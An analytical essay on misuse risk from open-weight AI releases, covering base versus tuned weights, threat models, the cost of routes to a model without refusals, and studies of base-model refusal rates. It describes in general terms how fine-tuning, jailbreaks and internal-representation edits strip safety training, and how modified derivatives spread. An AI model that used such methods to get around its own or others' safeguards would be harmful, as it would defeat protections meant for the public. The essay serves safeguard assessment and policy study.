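# Assessing the misuse risk of open-weight AI models when the base model has no safeguards

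## Base models, tuned models and open-weight releases

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what text it produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train the base model further to make it an assistant that follows instructions. This second stage usually includes safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to avoid harmful or biased output. The result is a tuned model, which developers often label "chat" or "instruct".

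Some developers publish the weights of both the base model and the tuned model, while others publish only the tuned model's weights. This choice affects the risk of misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. The safety results published with a release are usually for the tuned model, but if both versions are released, anyone who downloads them can run either one.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

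Pretraining starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, then moves on to more text. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program well requires some knowledge of chemistry or programming, so a model learns a great deal as it gets good at prediction.

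*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the technology company Meta pretrained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 1.7 million hours of processor time to pretrain. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that computation without paying for it, as the paper notes in its discussion of carbon emissions.

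A base model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may write four more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. To get answers from a base model, users and evaluators typically write out a few questions with their answers and leave the last answer blank. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model had not been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse requests. With five worked examples in the prompt, it still scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. With one example, it scored 85.0% on the trivia test TriviaQA.

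Meta then made the chat version in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on example requests paired with good responses. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the response politely declines. The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rated the model's outputs, and Meta trained reward models to predict their preferences. Meta used the reward models' scores to select the best of several sampled answers for more training, and to adjust the weights directly towards answers that score well. It repeated the cycle, collecting new ratings as the model improved.

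Safety fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. It trains the model to refuse dangerous questions but does not require removing the underlying facts from the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies. Developers can remove harmful material from the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the knowledge, or, as in refusal training, they can train a model that holds potentially dangerous knowledge to resist misuse.

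Tuning shapes a model's behaviour, but it also adds to the model's abilities, and more so in 2026 than in 2023. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining. The French company Mistral reports that three more weeks of it helped raise its Mistral Large 4 model's score on a test of command-line coding by 13 percentage points. Abilities with obvious potential for misuse improve too. According to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 from its predecessor GLM-5.2 through extensive post-training. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, repeats the company's scores on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, which were 24.4 for the older model and 54.4 for the newer. The base model is therefore no longer a reliable guide to the most that a release can do, because a tuned model with its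 refusals removed may well be more capable.

### Safeguards that stay on the developer's servers

Refusal training is only one of the safeguards against misuse of a commercial chatbot. People use a closed model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, and every request passes through servers the developer controls. The developer can run classifiers that screen prompts and outputs, check who its customers are, limit how fast they send requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also watermark generated images or text. If a model turns out to have a serious flaw, the developer can fix it for every user at once or go back to an earlier version.

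Developers stack these measures because they expect each of them to fail sometimes. Bengio and colleagues, who call this approach defence-in-depth, report that prompt-injection attacks, inputs crafted to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training misses one harmful request in ten and a separate filter also misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, only one request in a hundred gets past both. Real failures are probably correlated, so the true benefit is smaller, but it is large enough for the leading companies to rely on. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon, so they released them with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

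Very few of the protections for hosted models work for downloaded weights. A person running a model on their own computer sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has nothing to screen and no account to close. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) find that customer checks, input and output restrictions and oversight of deployment all depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, one of the firms whose releases it covers. Z.ai therefore has some interest in how the trade-offs are judged, though here the writers acknowledge a weakness of open release. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can still put filters around it, but those filters don't apply to copies that other people run.

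What remains is whatever the developer built into the weights, and the person who holds the weights can edit them.

Hardware still limits who can use open-weight models. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest Llama 2 model takes up about 14 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which Cornelißen calls a brutal hurdle. Tse and colleagues likewise expect that mainly people with substantial computing power and expertise will be able to run and retrain the largest models. Unlike a safeguard, this obstacle shrinks as chips get cheaper, and it hinders legitimate users such as hospitals as much as criminals.

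Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. If the developer deletes the download page, existing copies still work, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. If the model proves more dangerous than the developer thought, others have to respond, such as the platforms that host copies or the people defending likely targets. The developer's judgement of the risk on release day therefore has to hold up against methods of modifying models that nobody has invented yet, whereas the developer of a closed model can keep revising its judgement.

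### What Meta published with Llama 2

The Llama 2 release of 2023 is old by the field's standards, but it shows the problem clearly because Meta published the base model and the chat model, Llama 2-Chat, together and described its safety work at length. Anyone could obtain either model with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters.

Most of the safety work went into the chat model. Meta collected safety training data, tuned the model on it, and organised red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Human raters then judged responses from the chat models and competing models to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Touvron and colleagues caution that the set of prompts was limited, that the ratings were subjective, and that the content standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat. Meta tested the base models much more narrowly, on benchmarks for problems such as toxicity and bias.

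Meta also trained a model with 34 billion parameters and reported its results, but held it back. A footnote in the paper attributes this to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team." The decision was cautious, but red-teaming a chat model reveals failures that further tuning can correct in the chat model, and neither step changes the base model's weights. The delay could have protected people from misuse of the 34-billion-parameter base model only if the testing had led Meta to decide against publishing it at all.

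The paper's advice to outsiders is sensible, but it similarly presupposes a reader who wants the product to be safe, such as a company building a homework tutor. Meta had tested its models only in English and acknowledged that no testing could cover every scenario, so it told developers to carry out safety testing and tuning for their own applications of Llama 2-Chat before deploying them. It supplied a responsible use guide and sample code to help.

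### Which releases include base weights now

Whether developers release base weights varies, even within one company. Mistral lists a base and an instruct version of its Large 3 model, both released on 2 December 2025, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry confirms that the base weights are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that Mistral's small Ministral 3 models come in base, instruct and reasoning versions at all three sizes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also published base weights for Kimi K2 in 2025, in its *Kimi-K2-Base* repository. OpenAI published only tuned weights for gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models of August 2025, and tested beforehand what an adversary could get out of them by further training.

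The prominent releases of late 2026 look more like gpt-oss. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and those are the weights it promised to release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they appeared on Hugging Face in early November. Mistral says the Large 4 weights it released are from the improved model, after the additional reinforcement learning. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as an "agentic reasoning model", meaning a finished product for carrying out long tasks. Z.ai first held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, then put them on Hugging Face two weeks after announcing the model.

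| Release | Weights published | Base weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | No | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | None apparent | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | None apparent | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | None apparent | Yes |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | None apparent | Yes |

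"None apparent" is an inference from how the companies describe their released weights, and it is weaker than a developer's statement that it is keeping the base private. A base model can also appear in a separate repository or under the name of an earlier release. For example, K3.1 Pro descends from Kimi K3, so anyone assessing it also needs to check what Moonshot has published of K3. But Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, so the public Large 3 base is an older, separate model.

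Mistral and Moonshot both published base weights for a flagship model in 2025 and both appear to have stopped, though eight releases are too few to establish a trend. Safety concerns may have contributed, and so may commercial ones, since a base model is a convenient starting point for a competitor's product.

In either kind of release, the safety figures describe the tuned model as the developer shipped it. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks across three public test sets, the highest rate it has measured among open models. But anyone who downloads the weights can alter them or, where the developer has published a base model, start from that instead. It is therefore unclear how much a safety report on the tuned model can show about misuse of the whole release.

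## Threat models and what a safeguard is meant to stop

Before judging whether a safeguard works, an assessor has to say whom it should stop and what that person can do. Security specialists call this a threat model. Without one, a figure such as Mistral's 96.6% refusal rate is not enough to judge the safeguard.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states who might cause harm, what they want, what access they have to the AI model, and how much skill, money and time they can spend. Changing any one of these can change the assessment of a safeguard. For example, someone who has the weights can retrain the model if they have enough skill and money, but someone who can only use it through a chat window can't, however skilled they are.

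The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asks developers to identify the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and how much the model would help with each task. In one example, a criminal organisation and a nation state might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities automatically, but the guide treats them as separate threats because they would use it in different ways.

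*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), a research paper on making safeguards harder to remove from a model's weights, contains a precise threat model. The adversary has the weights and can change them freely. They want a model that scores as badly as possible on a safety test, and they have limited computing power, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. The paper excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around refusals. It also assumes that the adversary won't spend a significant fraction of the computation used in pretraining, since anyone who could afford that could train their own model without safeguards. (If the developer has published the base model, they already have one.)

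A safeguard's effectiveness can only be measured against an adversary with a specified budget. Let *S*(*θ*) be the safety score of a model with weights *θ*, and let *B* be the adversary's budget. The safeguard's score against this adversary is the lowest *S*(*θ′*) among all the modified weights *θ′* that the adversary can produce for *B* or less. With a budget of zero, that is *S*(*θ*), the score of the model as shipped. A bigger budget lets the adversary produce more modified weights, so the score can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. For example, a model might refuse 97% of harmful requests as shipped, 90% after the best attack costing up to $10, and 5% after the best attack costing up to $500.

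Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so the lowest score they find may be higher than the true minimum. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presents case studies in which tests overstated the durability of safeguards, and advises researchers to confine their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. However, real adversaries can use attacks that a narrow threat model excludes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate the prompt, or the model's internal representations as it processes text, with much less effort. A safeguard that survives 500 steps of fine-tuning could therefore still fail against an easier method that nobody tested.

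The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a developer whose usage policy forbids cyberattacks would require its safeguards to prevent customers from using the model to carry them out. Ideally, it would also name the threat actors it has in mind and state its assumptions. It could then test the safeguards against that requirement.

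### The dispute over Llama 2

In 2023, Pranav Gade and three co-authors showed that they could cheaply remove the safety fine-tuning from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. Gade described the work on the forum LessWrong as demonstrating a "failure mode" of releasing weights. Meta had red-teamed its models before release, but an adversary could modify the weights and make that testing irrelevant. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the co-authors, discusses the work in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

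A commenter called cfoster0 objected that this assumed "a very particular threat model". In cfoster0's view, Meta had tuned Llama 2 to give everyday users a chat model that was safe out of the box, while leaving technical users free to change its behaviour. Meta had also published the base weights, which made such changes easier. The commenter suspected that Meta's researchers would have emphatically said no if asked whether they were trying to prevent modification. cfoster0 therefore thought it unfair to fault the model for failing against an attack it was never designed to resist, and would have preferred Gade to argue directly that developers should defend against the more pessimistic threat.

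Gade replied that safety did seem to be one of Meta's primary concerns, since the Llama 2 paper discusses safety training at length and Meta had withheld the 34-billion-parameter model. But Gade's main point was that removing the safety training had taken few resources, so Meta and others should consider the threat and make a deliberate choice about it. Gade had expected the attack to succeed to some degree, but hadn't known what resources it would take. Gade also thought that assistants which outsiders had trained from the base model were arguably less helpful and pleasant than a chat model with its refusals removed. Gade based this on a handful of conversations, and planned to collect human ratings.

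cfoster0 responded that Meta had already made a deliberate choice, but had weighed the considerations differently. Had Meta been worried about people removing the guardrails, it would have been odd to publish models that had none, and it would presumably have tested whether fine-tuning could remove them. Gade said this made sense, and that the aim was to highlight the difference between a model that behaves safely out of the box and one whose safeguards are hard to remove, especially for people without a technical background.

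The 34-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence than either of them supposed. Both assumed that Meta had failed to make the model safe enough, but Touvron and colleagues say only that Meta lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. Meta also held back the base version at that size, which doesn't quite fit cfoster0's account, because a company concerned only with its chat model's behavior could have published the base model on schedule. But Meta might have preferred to release the two together. The base models it published at three other sizes are much better evidence that it wasn't trying to stop people from running a model without refusals.

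The exchange contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that Llama 2's safety tuning met its design goal. Meta's own tests support this, with the caveats Meta gave, and Gade's experiment is irrelevant to it because ordinary users don't retrain their chatbots. The second is that the design goal was too narrow. Gade's result is evidence for this, since more people can carry out a cheap attack than an expensive one, but one would also need to know who wants to misuse the model and how much harm they could do with it. Gade thought at the time that large-scale phishing or propaganda was the more likely misuse.

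It was reasonable for Meta to design the chat model's tuning for ordinary users, just as a carmaker designs a child lock for children. But publishing the weights also gives them to people who will modify them. The threat model for the decision to publish has to include those people, even if the developer concludes that the benefits of release outweigh the harm they might do.

### How one user's work helps another

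In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues sort the people who might make use of a frontier open-weight model into four tiers:

- **Ordinary users** run the model with existing software and don't modify its weights, though they may use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools for getting around refusals.
- **Skilled developers** have a single server and use publicly available tools to fine-tune or edit the model. These include LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.
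- **Professional teams** have the engineering capacity to fine-tune the full model and build agents with it, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a developer.

Tse and colleagues explain why the tiers should not be assessed separately. A safeguard that takes a professional team to remove will not necessarily hold against everyone below that level, because the team can remove it and publish the result as a derivative, a modified copy of the model. Ordinary users can then download and run the derivative without any of the team's skill.

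Suppose that removing a safeguard takes $50,000 of expert work, and that 10,000 people download the modified model. The work comes to $5 per user, which the downloaders don't have to pay. The safeguard's strength therefore depends on how much effort the most capable person willing to publish would need to remove it, even if that person intends no harm. On a hosted service, by contrast, the developer can block a method of attack after noticing it, so later users may not benefit from earlier users' work. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that hosted models have weaknesses too, since some companies let customers fine-tune them, which can override the guardrails.

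A derivative doesn't make all its users equally capable. They still need hardware that can run it, or someone to host it for them, and they need to know what to ask and what to do with the answers. The four tiers mostly describe ability with AI models, so they leave out much of what a person with a dangerous model still needs to cause serious harm.

### Describing the adversary before testing

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes adversaries more fully, rating them on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. It covers weapons and cyberattack risks.

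| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to run, extend and modify AI models | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs beyond known methods |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the relevant field, without AI help | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Number of people and how they coordinate | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
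| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money available to spend | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Duration of the effort, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang set the financial tiers partly by looking at what real attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. These figures help keep assumptions realistic, but they come from plots that investigators uncovered and from people who had no AI to help them. An adversary with AI help might achieve more with the same money.

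Zhang argues that developers should fill in a profile like this before they test a model, because otherwise nobody can interpret the results or compare them with anyone else's. For example, testers have to choose how many attempts to give the model at a task. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for a hundred. A tester who stops at five has assumed, knowingly or not, an adversary with little patience or money. Two laboratories could report very different results for the same model because they made different assumptions about the adversary.

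The timing matters because a developer that has already seen the results can choose an adversary to suit them. It could decide, for example, that the people it worries about would never have made a hundred attempts. Medical researchers and economists faced a similar problem with selective reporting, and many now commit to an analysis plan before a trial begins. Zhang proposes that AI developers likewise record their adversary profiles in advance. Zhang argues that companies worried about different threats can still share a single scheme, because it only requires them to describe those threats in terms that others can compare.

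The argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning and analogy rather than a trial showing that evaluations improve when developers use the taxonomy. A stated adversary profile would at least let developers follow the advice in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide to compare their testers' expertise, resources and time with the adversary's. If the testers have less, developers can compensate by giving them extra access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts.

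Current practice falls well short of this. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the frontier safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026, which set out how each company will test for severe risks and respond to them. The most specific came from the coding company Magic, which described a malicious actor with a talented computer science undergraduate's ability, three months and $1 million of computing. Anthropic gave undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example of the actor's background for weapons threats, but described no actor for cyberattacks. Others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actors for either weapons threats or cyberattacks. Companies may be more precise in their internal documents.

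Most of the detailed descriptions came from developers of closed models. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published any, although they have the least control over who uses their models. The four tiers that Z.ai has since published with Concordia AI are an improvement, but they give no figures for money or time.

### One tuned model and four adversaries

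The table describes four people or groups who might try to misuse a hypothetical tuned open-weight model that refuses almost all harmful requests when released. The fraud gang and the biologist come from two profiles in Zhang's paper, a small criminal group and a radicalised graduate researcher, while the teenager and the state programme are illustrative.

| Attribute | Curious teenager | Fraud gang | Lone biologist | State programme |
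|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts only | Builds software around models | Runs models locally | Modifies or trains models |
| Relevant knowledge | None | Knows the concepts | Graduate training | World-class |
| Organisation | Alone | Five people | Alone | Large institution |
| Infrastructure | Home computer | Its own dedicated systems | Shared university laboratory | Large facilities |
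| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | One to six months | Over six months |

The safeguard works against a merely curious teenager who asks how to make a bomb, gets a refusal and loses interest. This is the job cfoster0 ascribed to Llama 2's tuning. A determined teenager could look for a published jailbreak or a derivative model small enough to run at home, and might find one the same afternoon.

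The gang wants convincing messages and information about its targets within a week. If it had to spend a month removing the safeguard, it would probably turn to another tool or scheme. A safeguard can therefore deter people in a hurry even if it can be broken. But a published derivative with the safeguard already removed eliminates the delay, and the gang has more than enough skill and money to use one.

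The biologist already knows the textbook material, so a refusal to explain it makes little difference. Zhang suggests that the model would be more useful to such a person for planning and overcoming practical obstacles, and that developers should test for this with participants who have real expertise, not with undergraduates. Zhang's profile leaves unclear whether refusals would get in the biologist's way. It assigns the biologist to the tier of people who can run models themselves, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. A person who can run models could use a modified version that doesn't refuse. Someone who has only used chatbots may have to rely on a hosted model with all its safeguards, although with months to spend they could also learn to run a model themselves.

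Refusals are irrelevant to the state programme, because it can remove them or train its own model without them. The risk depends on whether the released weights add to the capabilities it already has, and they might. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If an open-weight model had similar abilities, its refusal rate would not show how much it could help such a programme.

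## The argument that safeguards on the tuned model fail against malicious actors

A state programme can ignore a tuned model's refusals because it has other ways to get what it wants. Critics of open-weight release say much the same about malicious actors in general, including ones with far less money and skill. Where the developer has published the base weights, their argument runs as follows:

1. The base weights hold the capability that matters for misuse.
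2. The base weights carry no trained refusals.
3. A malicious actor can make the base weights useful at a cost that is small beside the expected gain.
4. Such an actor takes the easiest route to a model that complies.
5. Therefore, safeguards on the tuned model do not reduce that actor's misuse, and refusal scores are no evidence about it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They warned that safe behaviour observed while a developer controls access may not last after release, because users can circumvent the safeguards and train in new capabilities. A more recent forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues more bluntly that guardrails added by fine-tuning offer "little to no defense" in open models, and that many developers of open models include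 few of them anyway.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If malicious actors usually gave up at the first refusal, the tuned model's safeguards would reduce misuse even with a base model without safeguards available on the same web page. The conclusion could still hold if the base weights were useless, because a malicious actor might get a compliant model some other way.

### The cheapest route to a compliant model

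An actor who wants a model that will do as it is told has four main options: start from the base weights, alter the tuned model, download a derivative that someone else has altered, or use another model altogether. Let *c* be the cost of each route to a particular actor, counting time, effort and the risk of getting caught as well as money. Let *W* be the most the actor would pay. The safeguard deters the actor only if

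min(*c*(base), *c*(tuned), *c*(derivative), *c*(other)) > *W*

The safeguard deters a malicious actor only if every way around it is too difficult or expensive for them. The actor must also have been willing to use the model without the safeguard, since otherwise something else deterred them.

*W* depends on how much the model improves the actor's prospects. If success is worth *G* to the actor, and the model raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a calculating actor would pay up to (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *G*. For a fraud worth $100,000, a model that raises the chance of success from 10% to 14% is worth $4,000.

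The table applies the formula to three actors, using invented figures. It assumes that the developer has published its base weights and built an unusually tough safeguard into the tuned model, and that nobody has published a derivative yet.

| Invented costs | Impulsive individual | Fraud gang | Skilled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | $900 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Altered tuned model | $15,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
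| Another model good enough for the purpose | $300 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| **Most the actor would pay** | **$50** | **$4,000** | **$200,000** |

The safeguard deters the individual, whose cheapest route costs $300, but not the gang, which uses the base weights for $2,500. If the developer had withheld the base weights, the gang would have given up, because its cheapest route would have been another model at $6,000. The skilled group goes ahead in either case, because it is willing to pay $10,000 to alter the tuned model.

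Suppose someone alters the tuned model and posts the result for free. If finding and running this derivative costs $20, the cheapest route falls to $20 for all three actors. That is below even the individual's limit, so the safeguard no longer deters anyone, and withholding the base weights would make no difference. Bengio and colleagues report that many models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards are already circulating.

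Strengthening a safeguard has no effect on an actor whose cheapest option already avoids it. If the developer raised the cost of altering the tuned model from $12,000 to $1 million, the gang would still pay $2,500 for the base model. The cheapest option also tends to get cheaper, because people keep publishing new models and derivatives while copies of the old ones remain in use. Seger and colleagues point out that malicious users have an incentive not to adopt safer versions.

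The table favors the developer in one respect. People who have a model's weights can cheaply undo the safeguards in them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds these safeguards much easier to remove than those of closed models.

### What a refusal score covers

Refusal scores measure how a tuned model responds to prompts. The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a typical one, its Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Models score higher on the index if they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index would be useful to a company choosing a model for its customer service desk, since its customers can only send prompts.

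CAISI (2026), the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI cautions that its tests measured resistance to prompts, which doesn't protect against someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves.

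A refusal score is evidence about an actor's misuse only if a lower score would have changed the actor's behavior. It probably is evidence about the impulsive individual in the table, at least until the free derivative appears. The gang never uses the model that the testers scored, so the score isn't evidence about its misuse.

### The dispute over "removing" safeguards

In September 2023, the activist Holly Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco building against the company's release of model weights. The protesters demanded that Meta stop its "irreversible proliferation" (insideHPC, *Protestors to Meta AI*, 2023). The announcement on LessWrong, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, warned that because the weights were public, "any safety measures can be removed".

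A commenter objected that Meta had also released base models, which had no safety measures, so it sounded misleading to talk about removing safety measures from the tuned models. Elmore had not realised that the base model was available and had taken the framing from research on undoing safety fine-tuning. Elmore promised to also mention the base release where possible, but still thought the ability to undo fine-tuning was important for safety.

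Someone in the thread also defended the original wording, replying that tuned models are arguably the most dangerous because people can more easily guide them towards specific objectives. On this view, releasing a tuned model with removable safeguards is worse than releasing a base model that never had any.

The commenter was right about Llama 2, and the correction matters in practice because talk of removing safeguards suggests that Meta could have solved the problem with a tougher one, which would have done nothing about the base weights. But, as noted in the reply, a base model without refusals still needs work before it is a good assistant, and an actor may find it easier to take a finished assistant and undo its refusals. This fits Gade's impression, from a handful of conversations, that altered chat models were more helpful than assistants outsiders had built from the base model.

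The easier route therefore depends on the two models. By late 2026, "removal" was a more accurate description than in 2023, because several prominent releases appear to include only tuned weights and tuning now contributes much more to a model's capabilities.

### How much capability the base weights hold

The growth of post-training is a serious problem for premise 1. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on a test of exploiting software flaws, apparently with the same base model. Someone with only that base model would not automatically have GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

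How much this matters depends on what post-training does. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, from creation, which extends what it can do. The training method alone isn't enough to tell which has happened. Reinforcement learning, for example, may only make existing behaviours more likely.

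Suppose a base model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts and the tuned model does so in 80%. The tuning could have only elicited an ability the base model already had. An actor who can automatically check whether an exploit works could let the base model try 60 times, for a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. For that actor, the base model's lower reliability only means more computing time. But someone following a model's laboratory instructions might take weeks to discover that one step was wrong, so the tuned model's reliability would help them much more.

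Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) attempts. A tuned model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 61% of attempts. Post-training may have taught the model nothing new about any single step, yet in practice only the tuned model can do the task. This is one reason the distinction between eliciting a capability and creating one is hard to apply to agents.

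Theoretical work points to a limit on what post-training can add. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers. If the base model almost never answers correctly, there are few successes to learn from. The paper proves that in the worst case, any post-training algorithm relying on such rewards may have to check exponentially many answers before it improves significantly on the base model. However, experiments on whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities have produced evidence on both sides, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the answer may depend on what the base model could do beforehand.

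If the limit holds in practice, a tuned model's success at a task suggests that the base model had at least some ability to do it. An actor with only the base weights would still have to repeat the developer's training to match the tuned model's performance, which is a great deal of work for a frontier model.

Defenders of the argument can avoid most of this difficulty by amending premise 1 to state that the published weights, taken together, hold the capability that matters. The developer has also published the tuned weights, which contain whatever capability post-training added, so an actor who finds the base model too weak can alter the tuned one. The amended argument depends less on the base model's lack of refusals and more on how easily people can remove the tuned model's refusals.

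### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that some base models refuse harmful instructions quite often, even though safety fine-tuning comes after pretraining. They gave 100 harmful instructions to small base models from three families, Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, and to a tuned version of each. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the tuned models refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless ones.

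One possible explanation is that the base models' pretraining data contained refusals. Web text since late 2022 includes conversations with ChatGPT, and developers increasingly filter their pretraining data or add synthetic text to it. Commenters on the study pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen2, a successor to one of the models tested, included examples of following instructions.

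LLaMA 1's base model refused about half the harmful requests, even though the web pages used to train it dated from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt. When the researchers altered its internal activations to induce more refusals, using a pattern taken from the base model itself, it often claimed that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. In a follow-up test in the comments, Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of the time. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often by claiming to be incapable. As one commenter noted, assistants commonly decline harmful instructions, so a model that predicts what an assistant would say will sometimes predict a refusal.

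*SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for other models that had only been pretrained. Developers can also deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, then adding them to the training data. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added safety reflections to pretraining and tested the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% against two versions trained with reflections.

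So premise 2 is too strong. It would be more accurate to say that most base models refuse less often and less consistently than their tuned versions, and that the difference depends on the developer's choice of pretraining data.

The correction does little to help the developer against a determined actor. A base model that refuses 48% of harmful requests does not refuse about half of them, even before the actor tries to change its behaviour. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying much on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's response. Refusals learned in pretraining are also stored in the weights, which anyone who downloads the model can train further. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data would be a bigger obstacle, because it would undermine premise 1.

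### What a usable model costs

A few worked examples in the prompt are often enough to get a base model to answer questions, and *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) explores the hypothesis that models already learn to follow instructions during pretraining. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for an actor who wants persuasive emails or answers to textbook questions.

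The argument is less plausible for an actor who wants an agent that can work through a network for hours. Developers produce such agents through long runs of reinforcement learning, and Mistral's final improvements to Large 4 alone took three weeks. Few criminals could repeat that from a base model, or would want to when they can download the finished agent. The tuned model is therefore probably the easiest route to advanced misuse.

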